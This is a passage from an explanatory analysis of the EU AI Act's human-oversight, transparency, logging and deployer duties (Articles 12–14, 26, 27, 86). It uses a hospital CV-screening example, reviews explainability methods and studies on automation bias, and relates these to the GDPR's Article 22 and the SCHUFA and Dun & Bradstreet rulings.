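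| On the loop, in advance | A person sets how sensitive the emergency brake is | No, the car brakes too fast for anyone to react |

One driver can be in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, so it makes little sense to apply one of these labels to a whole car or a whole CV tool. A provider has to choose an arrangement for each of the system's decisions.

### Does Article 14 require a person in every decision?

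Baum and Laux argue that an overseer watches the decision-making process from outside and has the preparation and power to step in when necessary. The overseer does not have to take part in every decision. Taking part is not enough either, because someone can be in the loop and click "approve" all day without thinking about the decisions.

They contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. People commonly read that rule as requiring a person in the decision, but a person who adds nothing might satisfy its wording. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a well-prepared overseer who can intervene may protect people better than a bored one who must sign off on every decision.

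The text mostly supports Baum and Laux. Article 14(4) lists things that overseers must be *able* to do, and approving each output is not among them. Article 14(5) also supports their reading, although they do not use it. For remote biometric identification, it requires "in addition" that people confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 already required approval of every output. The drafting history is consistent with this reading too, since the White Paper's option of prior human approval never became a general rule.

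*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* similarly concludes that the article requires a person who can override the system rather than a person who is present. This distinction is a little too sharp, because the power to override is of little use unless someone is monitoring the system closely enough to know when to use it.

Others read the article more strictly. The recruitment checklist covers whether a person "remains in control of individual decision-making processes", and lists mandatory intervention steps as an example of built-in oversight. AESIA usually recommends in-the-loop validation for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to validate, and advises against on-the-loop oversight. It says both its example systems, the insulin pump and the aid system, need a person to validate each output.

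This disagreement is partly about words. AESIA objects to oversight that begins after an automated action has taken effect, because the damage to people's rights may be hard to reverse. That objection has less force against Baum and Laux's "switch", which also includes a person who can veto an output before it takes effect. AESIA's reasoning is also about risk and reversibility, which Article 14(3) already makes relevant. An approval step may well be the only adequate measure for an insulin dose, but that does not mean every high-risk system needs one.

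Article 14(4)(d) applies "in any particular situation", so overseers must be able to reject an individual output, and weekly audits or limits set in advance are not enough by themselves. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that setting rules in advance is compatible with Article 14 for AI agents, but they present it as a complement to intervention during operation. Baum and Laux's categories have no obvious place for someone who reopens one rejected application after the rejection email has been sent, since their periodic reviewer changes only future decisions. Such a person must count as an overseer, because Article 14 expressly mentions reversal.

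Baum and Laux's broader claim, that an overseer as such is never a necessary part of the decision, fits the Act less well, though they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. The two people who confirm a biometric match are a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and Recital 73 calls this "an enhanced human oversight requirement". The narrower conclusion still stands: Article 14 generally requires supervision with a real power to intervene in individual cases, and it requires prior approval only where nothing weaker would control the risk.

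A lender or employer may need to involve a person in a decision under data protection law, even if Article 14 does not require it. The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, and the Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Often that person will also be the only available overseer. A recruiter who must approve each rejection is then checking a process they are part of, and their backlog gives them a reason to approve quickly. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable and propose giving someone at another level, such as a compliance officer, an independent view of the results.

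### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires at least two qualified people to each confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Such a system might, for example, compare faces in a crowd with a database. AESIA distinguishes this from comparing a face with a small set chosen in advance, as a phone or an office door does.

The system can still produce a match and alert the staff, but it cannot trigger a consequence, such as locking a turnstile, before both people have confirmed the match. If either person disagrees, the deployer may not act on the match.

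Under Recital 73, the two people who carry out the check can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

The second person adds more when the two checks are more independent. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in a hundred. But false matches tend to involve people who look alike, so when one checker is fooled, the other often will be too. The second checker may also defer to the first. A provider can reduce this deference by hiding the first checker's verdict until the second has entered theirs, although the recital does not mention this.

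The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum leaves open whether one person must still confirm the match. Read literally, it removes the "separate verification by at least two natural persons" without replacing it, but a court could decide that it removes only the need for a second person. Under the literal reading, Article 14(4) would still let a border guard disregard a match, but Article 14 would not stop the guard from acting on one that nobody had checked.

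## What must be built in so that a person can interpret the output?

Article 13(1) requires the provider to design and develop the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 13(2) and (3) require instructions for use. A CV-screening tool whose output deployers cannot interpret fails the design requirement, even if its instructions are well written.

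### How much transparency is enough

The Act does not define "sufficiently". The European Commission's consolidated text adds only that the "type and degree" of transparency must be appropriate for the provider and deployer to meet their obligations in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. These include the deployer's duties to assign human oversight and monitor the system, so the standard depends on what those tasks require.

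A recruiter who reviews individual rejections needs reasons for individual scores, while a personnel manager who monitors the tool needs error rates over several months. Neither needs the source code. Affected people's right to an explanation is in a different chapter (Article 86), which is one more reason to doubt that Article 13 obliges providers to build systems that support this right.

*Recital 72*, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes further than the article it accompanies. It calls for a design that enables deployers to "understand how the AI system works" as well as its strengths and limitations. It also calls for transparency that helps them choose the right system, so some of the information has to reach an employer before it buys. A recital guides the interpretation of an article but cannot add a duty that the article lacks.

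The idea of planning for transparency from the start is older than the AI Act. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, modelled it on privacy by design, the principle that engineers should plan for data protection from the beginning instead of adding it at the end. Privacy by design started as a set of broad principles in the 1990s and later became binding law in the GDPR. Felzmann and colleagues wanted to make a similar development possible for transparency, and proposed nine principles in three phases:

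- **Designing the system:** act early, treat transparency as part of the whole decision process, and fit the information to its audience.
- **Informing people about it:** explain the data and how the system processes them, the decision criteria and their justification, and the risks.
- **Managing it afterwards:** allow audits, answer questions and concerns, and publish regular reports.

Article 13 covers several of the same points. The instructions it requires must be comprehensible to deployers and disclose risks, and the logs required by Article 12 make some auditing possible. But Article 13 does not require a provider to justify its decision criteria. If a provider disclosed that its CV tool deducts points for parental leave, discrimination law, not Article 13, would determine whether the deduction is allowed.

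Felzmann and colleagues describe their principles as a tool for reflection, not a technical method, and they don't think more transparency is always better. It can expose personal data, help people game a system, or shift responsibility to users who lack the time and knowledge to use the information. The last risk also exists under Article 13, since a provider could disclose a serious weakness on page 80 of the manual and blame the recruiter for missing it.

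### What the instructions for use must contain

The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Complete documents are rarely concise, so a provider could give recruiters a two-page summary followed by the full details.

The table lists everything that Article 13(3) requires, with invented entries for a CV tool that a hospital uses to hire nurses.

| Required information | Useless entry | Useful entry |
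|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | "Contact your reseller" | Name, address and a support desk that can answer questions about scores |
| Intended purpose | "Improves recruitment" | "Ranks applications for nursing posts; not for promotions or dismissals" |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what affects them | "95% accurate" | "Experts agreed with 88% of 'unsuitable' ratings in our tests, but only 71% for scanned CVs" |
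| Known or foreseeable risks, including from misuse | "Use responsibly" | "Using the ranking as a cut-off hides qualified people with career breaks" |
| Technical ability to help explain outputs (where applicable) | "Uses explainable AI" | "Shows the three facts that lowered a score most, but not what would have changed the result" |
| Performance for particular groups (when appropriate) | "Fair to everyone" | "Underrates 9% of applicants with domestic diplomas and 21% with foreign ones" |
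| Input specifications or other relevant information about the data (when appropriate) | "Accepts all common formats" | "Reads German and English; training data came from large hospitals only" |
| Information for interpreting the output (where applicable) | "Higher is better" | "34 is a number of points, not a percentile; ignore differences below 5" |
| Changes the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment, if any | "We update regularly" | "Retraining every quarter can move a score by up to 3 points" |
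| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | "A human should review results" | "Recruiters can reopen a rejection for 24 hours; the reasons appear beside the score" |
| Computing needs, lifetime and maintenance | "Runs in any browser" | "We support this version until 2031; install updates monthly" |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs (where relevant) | "Logs available on request" | "Export them weekly; column F shows the recruiter's change" |

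The useful entries tell a recruiter when to doubt a score or what to check. The useless ones may all be true, but they would not change what a recruiter does. Recital 72 recommends concrete instructions, with examples of the system's limitations and of its intended and precluded uses. It also recommends that providers consider what their target deployers are likely to know. The instructions must also be in a language those deployers easily understand, as determined by each member state.

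Much of the same information goes into the technical documentation, but for different readers. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, separates facts that stay stable, such as the intended purpose, from facts about a particular model, such as its accuracy or its results for different groups. The distinction is useful to a provider that retrains its tool every quarter, because an update may change the error rate for foreign diplomas but will not change the contact details.

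### Logs that let a deployer reconstruct a decision

If a rejected nurse complains three months later, the hospital needs a record of what happened to that application, because the instructions describe only how the tool generally behaves. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events, or logs, throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

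The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out for themselves what to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* suggests logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes.

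For the nurse's complaint, the log should also identify the model version and keep the explanation the recruiter saw. If the provider has since retrained the tool, rerunning her application may produce a different score with different reasons.

Even a complete technical log might show only that the tool produced a score of 34 at 14:02 and sent a rejection the next day, not whether a recruiter opened the application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls this missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes that logs also record oversight checkpoints, transfers of authority and who was responsible for the final decision. According to the paper, ordinary system logs are insufficient for compliance where people and AI work together on high-risk decisions.

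That is debatable as a reading of the law, because Article 12 expressly requires the names of the people involved only for biometric matches. The legislators could have required them elsewhere but did not. The recommendation is still sound engineering advice, since an employer can hardly monitor oversight if its records contain nothing about the overseer.

### Does Article 13 require an explainable model?

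Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a provider may sell a high-risk "black box", a model whose workings people cannot follow. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Act neither bans such models nor requires explainable AI, the techniques that aim to show why a system produced an output. The paper analysed the draft law, but the final wording, if anything, strengthens its argument, because the negotiators dropped Parliament's demand that providers use all available technical means.

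The instructions also support them, because the words "where applicable" limit the entries on explaining and interpreting outputs. This suggests that providers of some lawful systems have nothing to report there.

There is also a practical argument against requiring explanations. Explanation techniques have serious limitations, so a legal requirement could push providers to add explanations that sound convincing but are wrong. And people can interpret some outputs without knowing how they were produced. Someone who uses a pregnancy test needs to know what the second line means and how often the test is wrong, but not the chemistry.

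Those who think that black boxes must give way to transparent models can reply that the qualifiers don't limit the design duty in Article 13(1). "Where applicable" limits only certain entries in a document. "When appropriate" helps a provider even less, since it covers only the entries on particular groups and on data. The entry on oversight has no qualifier and must include the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, so the legislators apparently expected every high-risk system to have some.

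The pregnancy test is also a poor comparison for many Annex III systems. Its user has one question, and a doctor can check the answer. A recruiter has to judge whether a particular applicant's low score is justified, which general error rates cannot show.

Article 13 probably requires that a person can interpret the output, but lets the provider choose how to achieve this. An opaque model that detects cracks in a lift cable might comply if its alarm shows the engineer where to look and the instructions give its error rates. A tool that gives recruiters only a score for each CV is unlikely to comply. The provider could use a simpler model, add reasons to a complex model's scores, or replace the score with findings that the recruiter can check against the CV. A draft European standard on transparency may narrow these choices.

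### How the main methods work and where they mislead

**Inherently interpretable models** are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. For example, a tool that scores CVs could give 20 points for a licence and 3 for each year of experience. The calculation itself is the explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of black-box models with separate explanations.

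Using a readable formula may reduce accuracy, since Felzmann and colleagues note that more accurate systems are often harder to interpret. It can also falsely reassure the person using it. For example, a recruiter may see that a postcode is worth 5 points without realising that it stands in for ethnic origin.

**Feature attribution** divides an output among the model's inputs, or features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examine SHAP, one of the most popular methods of this kind. SHAP breaks a score down as follows:

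f(x) = E[f(X)] + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φₙ(x)

Here f(x) is the applicant's score, E[f(X)] is the average score of all applicants, and each Φ is the contribution of one feature.

Suppose a CV tool considers only two features, and the four possible combinations are equally common among applicants:

| | Under five years' experience | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | 26 points | 34 points |
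| Licence | 50 points | 90 points |

The average is 50. An experienced applicant without a licence scores 34, which is 16 points below it. SHAP adds the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes:

- **Licence first:** applicants without a licence average 30, so the missing licence counts for −20. Adding the experience brings the score to 34, which is +4.
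- **Experience first:** experienced applicants average 62, so the experience counts for +12. Adding the missing licence brings the score to 34, which is −28.

The licence therefore contributes −24 on average and the experience +8, and 50 − 24 + 8 = 34.

A recruiter who sees "licence: −24" may conclude that the applicant would have scored 58 with a licence. The table shows that the score would have been 90. If the shortlist starts at 70, the recruiter would wrongly believe that the applicant would have missed it even with a licence. The −24 is calculated correctly, but it compares the applicant with an average pool, half of whom also lack the licence, and it combines the licence's effect on experienced and inexperienced people.

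Günther and colleagues show the same problem with a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to the one in their example, the SHAP contribution of age rose with age, so a doctor would expect an older patient to have a higher predicted risk. But when they increased only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The contributions of other features can also change with age, and a plot of the age contribution doesn't show this. The plot is reliable only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, or is nearly additive for similar patients.

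A ranking of features by importance can be unstable when the features are correlated. Age and experience usually rise together, for example, so a model can rely on either, and retraining on the same task can change which comes first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper concludes that a provider relying on one model's SHAP ranking for its transparency documentation fails Article 13(1).

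That conclusion is too strong, because a recruiter uses one trained model, and a ranking may describe that model well even if a retrained version would give a different ranking. The instability does matter after an update, or if an employer treats the ranking as evidence about what makes a good nurse.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change that would have led to a different result. In the CV example, the tool could show that the applicant would have scored 90 with a licence, which is what the recruiter wanted to know. But the tool shows only a few of what are usually many possible counterfactuals. If it also deducted points for career breaks, it could correctly list the missing licence but omit that the applicant would also have made the shortlist without the parental leave.

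A counterfactual can also become out of date before the person has finished acting on it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and returns two years later with the $14,000, but she is now 34, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently. With an irregular model, even saving more than the bank suggested could lead to another refusal.

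A counterfactual is stable if the favourable decision holds throughout a range of values around it. It provably gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if it is unstable and the same advice would also fail for very similar applicants. The proposed solution is for the provider to calculate these limits and state them on an "explanation card". One card, based on old data, advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It states that this advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job could change the result.

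The cards suit Article 13 because the provider can test the model's behaviour and the deployer usually cannot. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether people misread explanations less often with the cards to future studies.

**Displayed uncertainty** shows the user how likely an output is to be right. It helps only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs marked as 80% certain are correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. A CV tool could be well calibrated on average but overconfident about candidates with foreign diplomas, so the provider should check calibration separately for each group.

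There is some evidence for giving people uncertainty information. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, report that in 2024 it led to better decisions than a prediction alone. Explaining uncertainty in words looks less promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that such explanations were expected to help people assess claims better than explanations of the system's verdict, but the two did not differ in the predicted ways. Participants also reported using explanations less often when the system was wrong, which is when they needed them most.

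### Do explanations help people spot wrong outputs?

An explanation can improve decisions by leading people to accept more right outputs or to reject more wrong ones, but only the second catches the system's errors. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they become no better at noticing its mistakes.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured separately how explanations affect people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with AI advice, and half also received written explanations. The advice was right for three-quarters of the listings in the pool. The explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed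 from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Some participants also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. This made them reject wrong advice less often, in 35.8% of cases instead of 41.9%. People took agreement between the verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to correctness. Even the group with the most information was right only 66.9% of the time, while the AI alone would have scored 75%.

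Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern with 320 participants, who predicted students' exam results or people's incomes. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably change their accuracy. In a smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people shown a wrong prediction were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they read the explanation.

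Earlier experiments had similar results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, according to Mishra and colleagues. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists the same work among studies in which explanations increased accuracy, but its comparison includes people who had no AI help, so it mixes the benefit of the explanation with that of the prediction. Also in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a more interpretable model can make people overconfident, according to the summary in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

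Most of these participants were laypeople with little at stake, so experts might do better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 patient cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw the plain diagnosis.

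Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, 63% to 80% when they saw the list, and 25% to 31% when they saw the plain diagnosis. The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 otherwise. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the comparison was limited to cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

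The figures on wrong advice also come from only four to seven patients per format. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader review of 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested safety, for example by including wrong outputs on purpose, and of these, two found an improvement and two found harm.

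Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, were the most common type of explanation but performed poorly in the better studies. In one, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps did not improve accuracy significantly (88.5%), and 31% of the changes they prompted were wrong. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

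*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports more encouraging results. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. However, 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanations, and the average does not show whether the group caught more of the AI's errors.

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two designs that improved safety made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed them similar past cases, and the other gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both are promising, but they were tested with only 16 and 10 participants.

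Explanations also seem to work better when people can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them. With citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation, though these were ratings rather than decisions.

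For the hospital's CV tool, this favours a message such as "no nursing licence found" over the figure "licence: −24", which would give a recruiter no reason to check the CV. The message would link to the pages that the software searched, and a recruiter who found the licence on page three would know that the score was wrong.

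## What must the organisation that uses the system add?

The employer must give the recruiter time to open the document and find the licence on page three, and permission to change the result, or the applicant won't benefit. Article 26 of the AI Act lists what the deployer of a high-risk system, here the employer, must do. It starts to apply on the same dates as Articles 13 and 14.

### Running the system and watching it

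The deployer's most important duty under Article 26, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these words.

At the hospital that uses a CV tool to hire nurses, a competent recruiter knows which foreign diplomas qualify someone to work as a nurse, and a trained one knows that the tool reads scanned CVs badly. A recruiter with authority can put an applicant back on the shortlist without asking the head of personnel. Support is the vaguest of the four requirements and probably the most expensive. It could include enough hours to read the applications and a manager who backs the recruiter when an override turns out badly.

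The hospital must also take measures to ensure that its staff follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions require a second recruiter to check fifty rejections a week, the hospital must provide one. Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its resources, so it can decide who does the checks and when, but it cannot drop them. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

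The hospital must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. An employer with no other way to screen applications will probably be slow to conclude that its tool poses such a danger.

The organisation must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to others, including the authority. Under the Act, these incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination caused by the tool could qualify. The hospital would then have to report something it might be liable for.

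Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If rejected applicants have a year to sue, deployers have good reason to keep the logs that long, although data protection law may require earlier deletion.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Act does not require their agreement, but national laws and collective agreements can give workers more protection. Under a separate rule, deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, including outsiders such as job applicants, that they are subject to the system.

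Some deployers will be exempt from these duties for years. The exemption for systems already on the market applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers, so a private employer using an exempt CV tool may have no duties under Article 26.

### Who can prevent automation bias?

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias badly. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but it occurs at the deployer's workplace. The psychological research the paper draws on links the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the social environment, as well as screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many applications a recruiter has to review, for example.

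Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading it together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training and support include preparing overseers for the bias. They consider this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

They also object that the Act focuses on awareness, although some measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. This objection has less force against Article 26, which requires deployers to give the people overseeing the system the necessary support. A recruiter with ninety seconds per application arguably lacks that support, whether or not they have heard of automation bias. On that reading, the deployer's duty is broader than the provider's.

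The provider can also influence working conditions through its instructions. If the instructions set a maximum of twenty reviews an hour, the deployer has to respect it. But a company that sells its tool as a way to save time has little reason to set such a limit. The imbalance that Laux and Ruschemeier describe is therefore real, but smaller than a reading of Article 14 alone would suggest.

They also raise the opposite danger. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, so a provider might try to comply by making overseers doubt every output. Overseers would then reject more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and possibly an applicant whom the tool had rightly ranked first.

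#### Can an authority enforce the duty?

Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused the error. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, often in an experiment. Proving bias also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this last problem with a hiring tool whose provider sets its own fairness threshold, under which the selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the result may have trusted the tool too much, or may have sensibly concluded that a difference of one person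 proves little. The provider's threshold is not decisive, because the overseer has to consider EU discrimination law.

For now, they see expert testimony as the only viable way to prove automation bias. Experts could examine what overseers were told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

A breach of Article 26 is easier to prove, because an authority can show that the hospital gave a recruiter too little support without proving what the recruiter was thinking. Logs showing three hundred approvals in forty minutes, or eight seconds each, would be strong evidence. Less extreme cases will be harder, because the Act sets no maximum caseload. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but set no deadline for them.

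### The weaker duty to support AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, has imposed a training duty on deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

Lawmakers weakened the AI literacy duty in July 2026, mainly citing the burden on smaller companies. When deployers take measures to support literacy, they must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which the system will be used and the people it will be used on.

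The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* interprets the new wording as less strict and less measurable. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. Its AI Office has collected examples from organisations since February 2025, but an organisation that follows them is not presumed to comply.

Under Article 26, a hospital recruiter has to know the weaknesses of the particular tool being used, so a general course on how AI works would not be enough, even though it might well satisfy Article 4.

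### Assessing the effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an Annex III system. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A public hospital would have to carry out the assessment before using the CV tool, but a supermarket chain would not.

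The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will implement human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

In a useful assessment, the hospital would name the recruiters who review rejections, estimate how many each can read in a day, and explain how a nurse can ask for a second look, rather than write only that "a human reviews all decisions". The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval before it starts using the tool.

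The deployer must update the assessment if the facts change. It can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including one by the provider, but a provider's assessment cannot cover facts specific to the deployer, such as how many recruiters a hospital employs.

Many deployers also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The Omnibus lets them refer to it or copy relevant parts instead of writing the same thing twice. The AI Office must develop a questionnaire for the purpose.

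### What can a rejected applicant claim?

An applicant has four main rights under the two laws:

| Right | When it applies | What the person can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | An Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about the person | To be told that they are subject to the system |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The deployer bases a decision with significant effects on an Annex III system's output | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
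| Information (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Protection from automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects | Not to be subject to it, unless an exception applies |

Article 86's main advantage over the GDPR rights is that it covers decisions a person takes with help from an AI system. It applies only if the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not cover critical infrastructure or the regulated products in Annex I. It also gives the applicant no right to a new decision, so a rejected nurse would have to challenge the result under another law.

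It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An employer would probably argue that it has no duty to explain a decision before then.

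Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

#### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

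SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

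The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object. The Court did not define "strongly".

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

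In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for information about the logic involved, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

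That is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could still choose a true but unrevealing example.

Companies cannot refuse to disclose information merely by claiming it is a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

### How a ban on automation differs from a duty of oversight

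Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how much a person contributed to a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux see a loophole in the GDPR's wording that would let an organisation satisfy it with a clerk who approves everything. The *SCHUFA* judgment makes this much harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Court considered the whole lending process and not just who was formally responsible. They conclude that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

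Suppose a trained loan officer has the time and authority to override a credit score but follows it in 98 cases out of 100, because the score is usually right. This could be effective oversight under the AI Act. Under *SCHUFA*, the bank may still be drawing strongly on the score, in which case the bank needs one of the three exceptions.

A use of AI can also be allowed under the GDPR but breach the AI Act. If a customer explicitly consents to an automated loan decision, the GDPR may allow it, but the bank must still assign people to oversee a high-risk system. A recruiter who reads every CV and gives little weight to an opaque score is probably not making an automated decision under the GDPR, but the system's provider may still have breached Article 13 of the AI Act.

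The AI Act and the GDPR also don't cover the same software. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's own scoring system probably does not meet the AI Act's definition of AI. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to it regardless.

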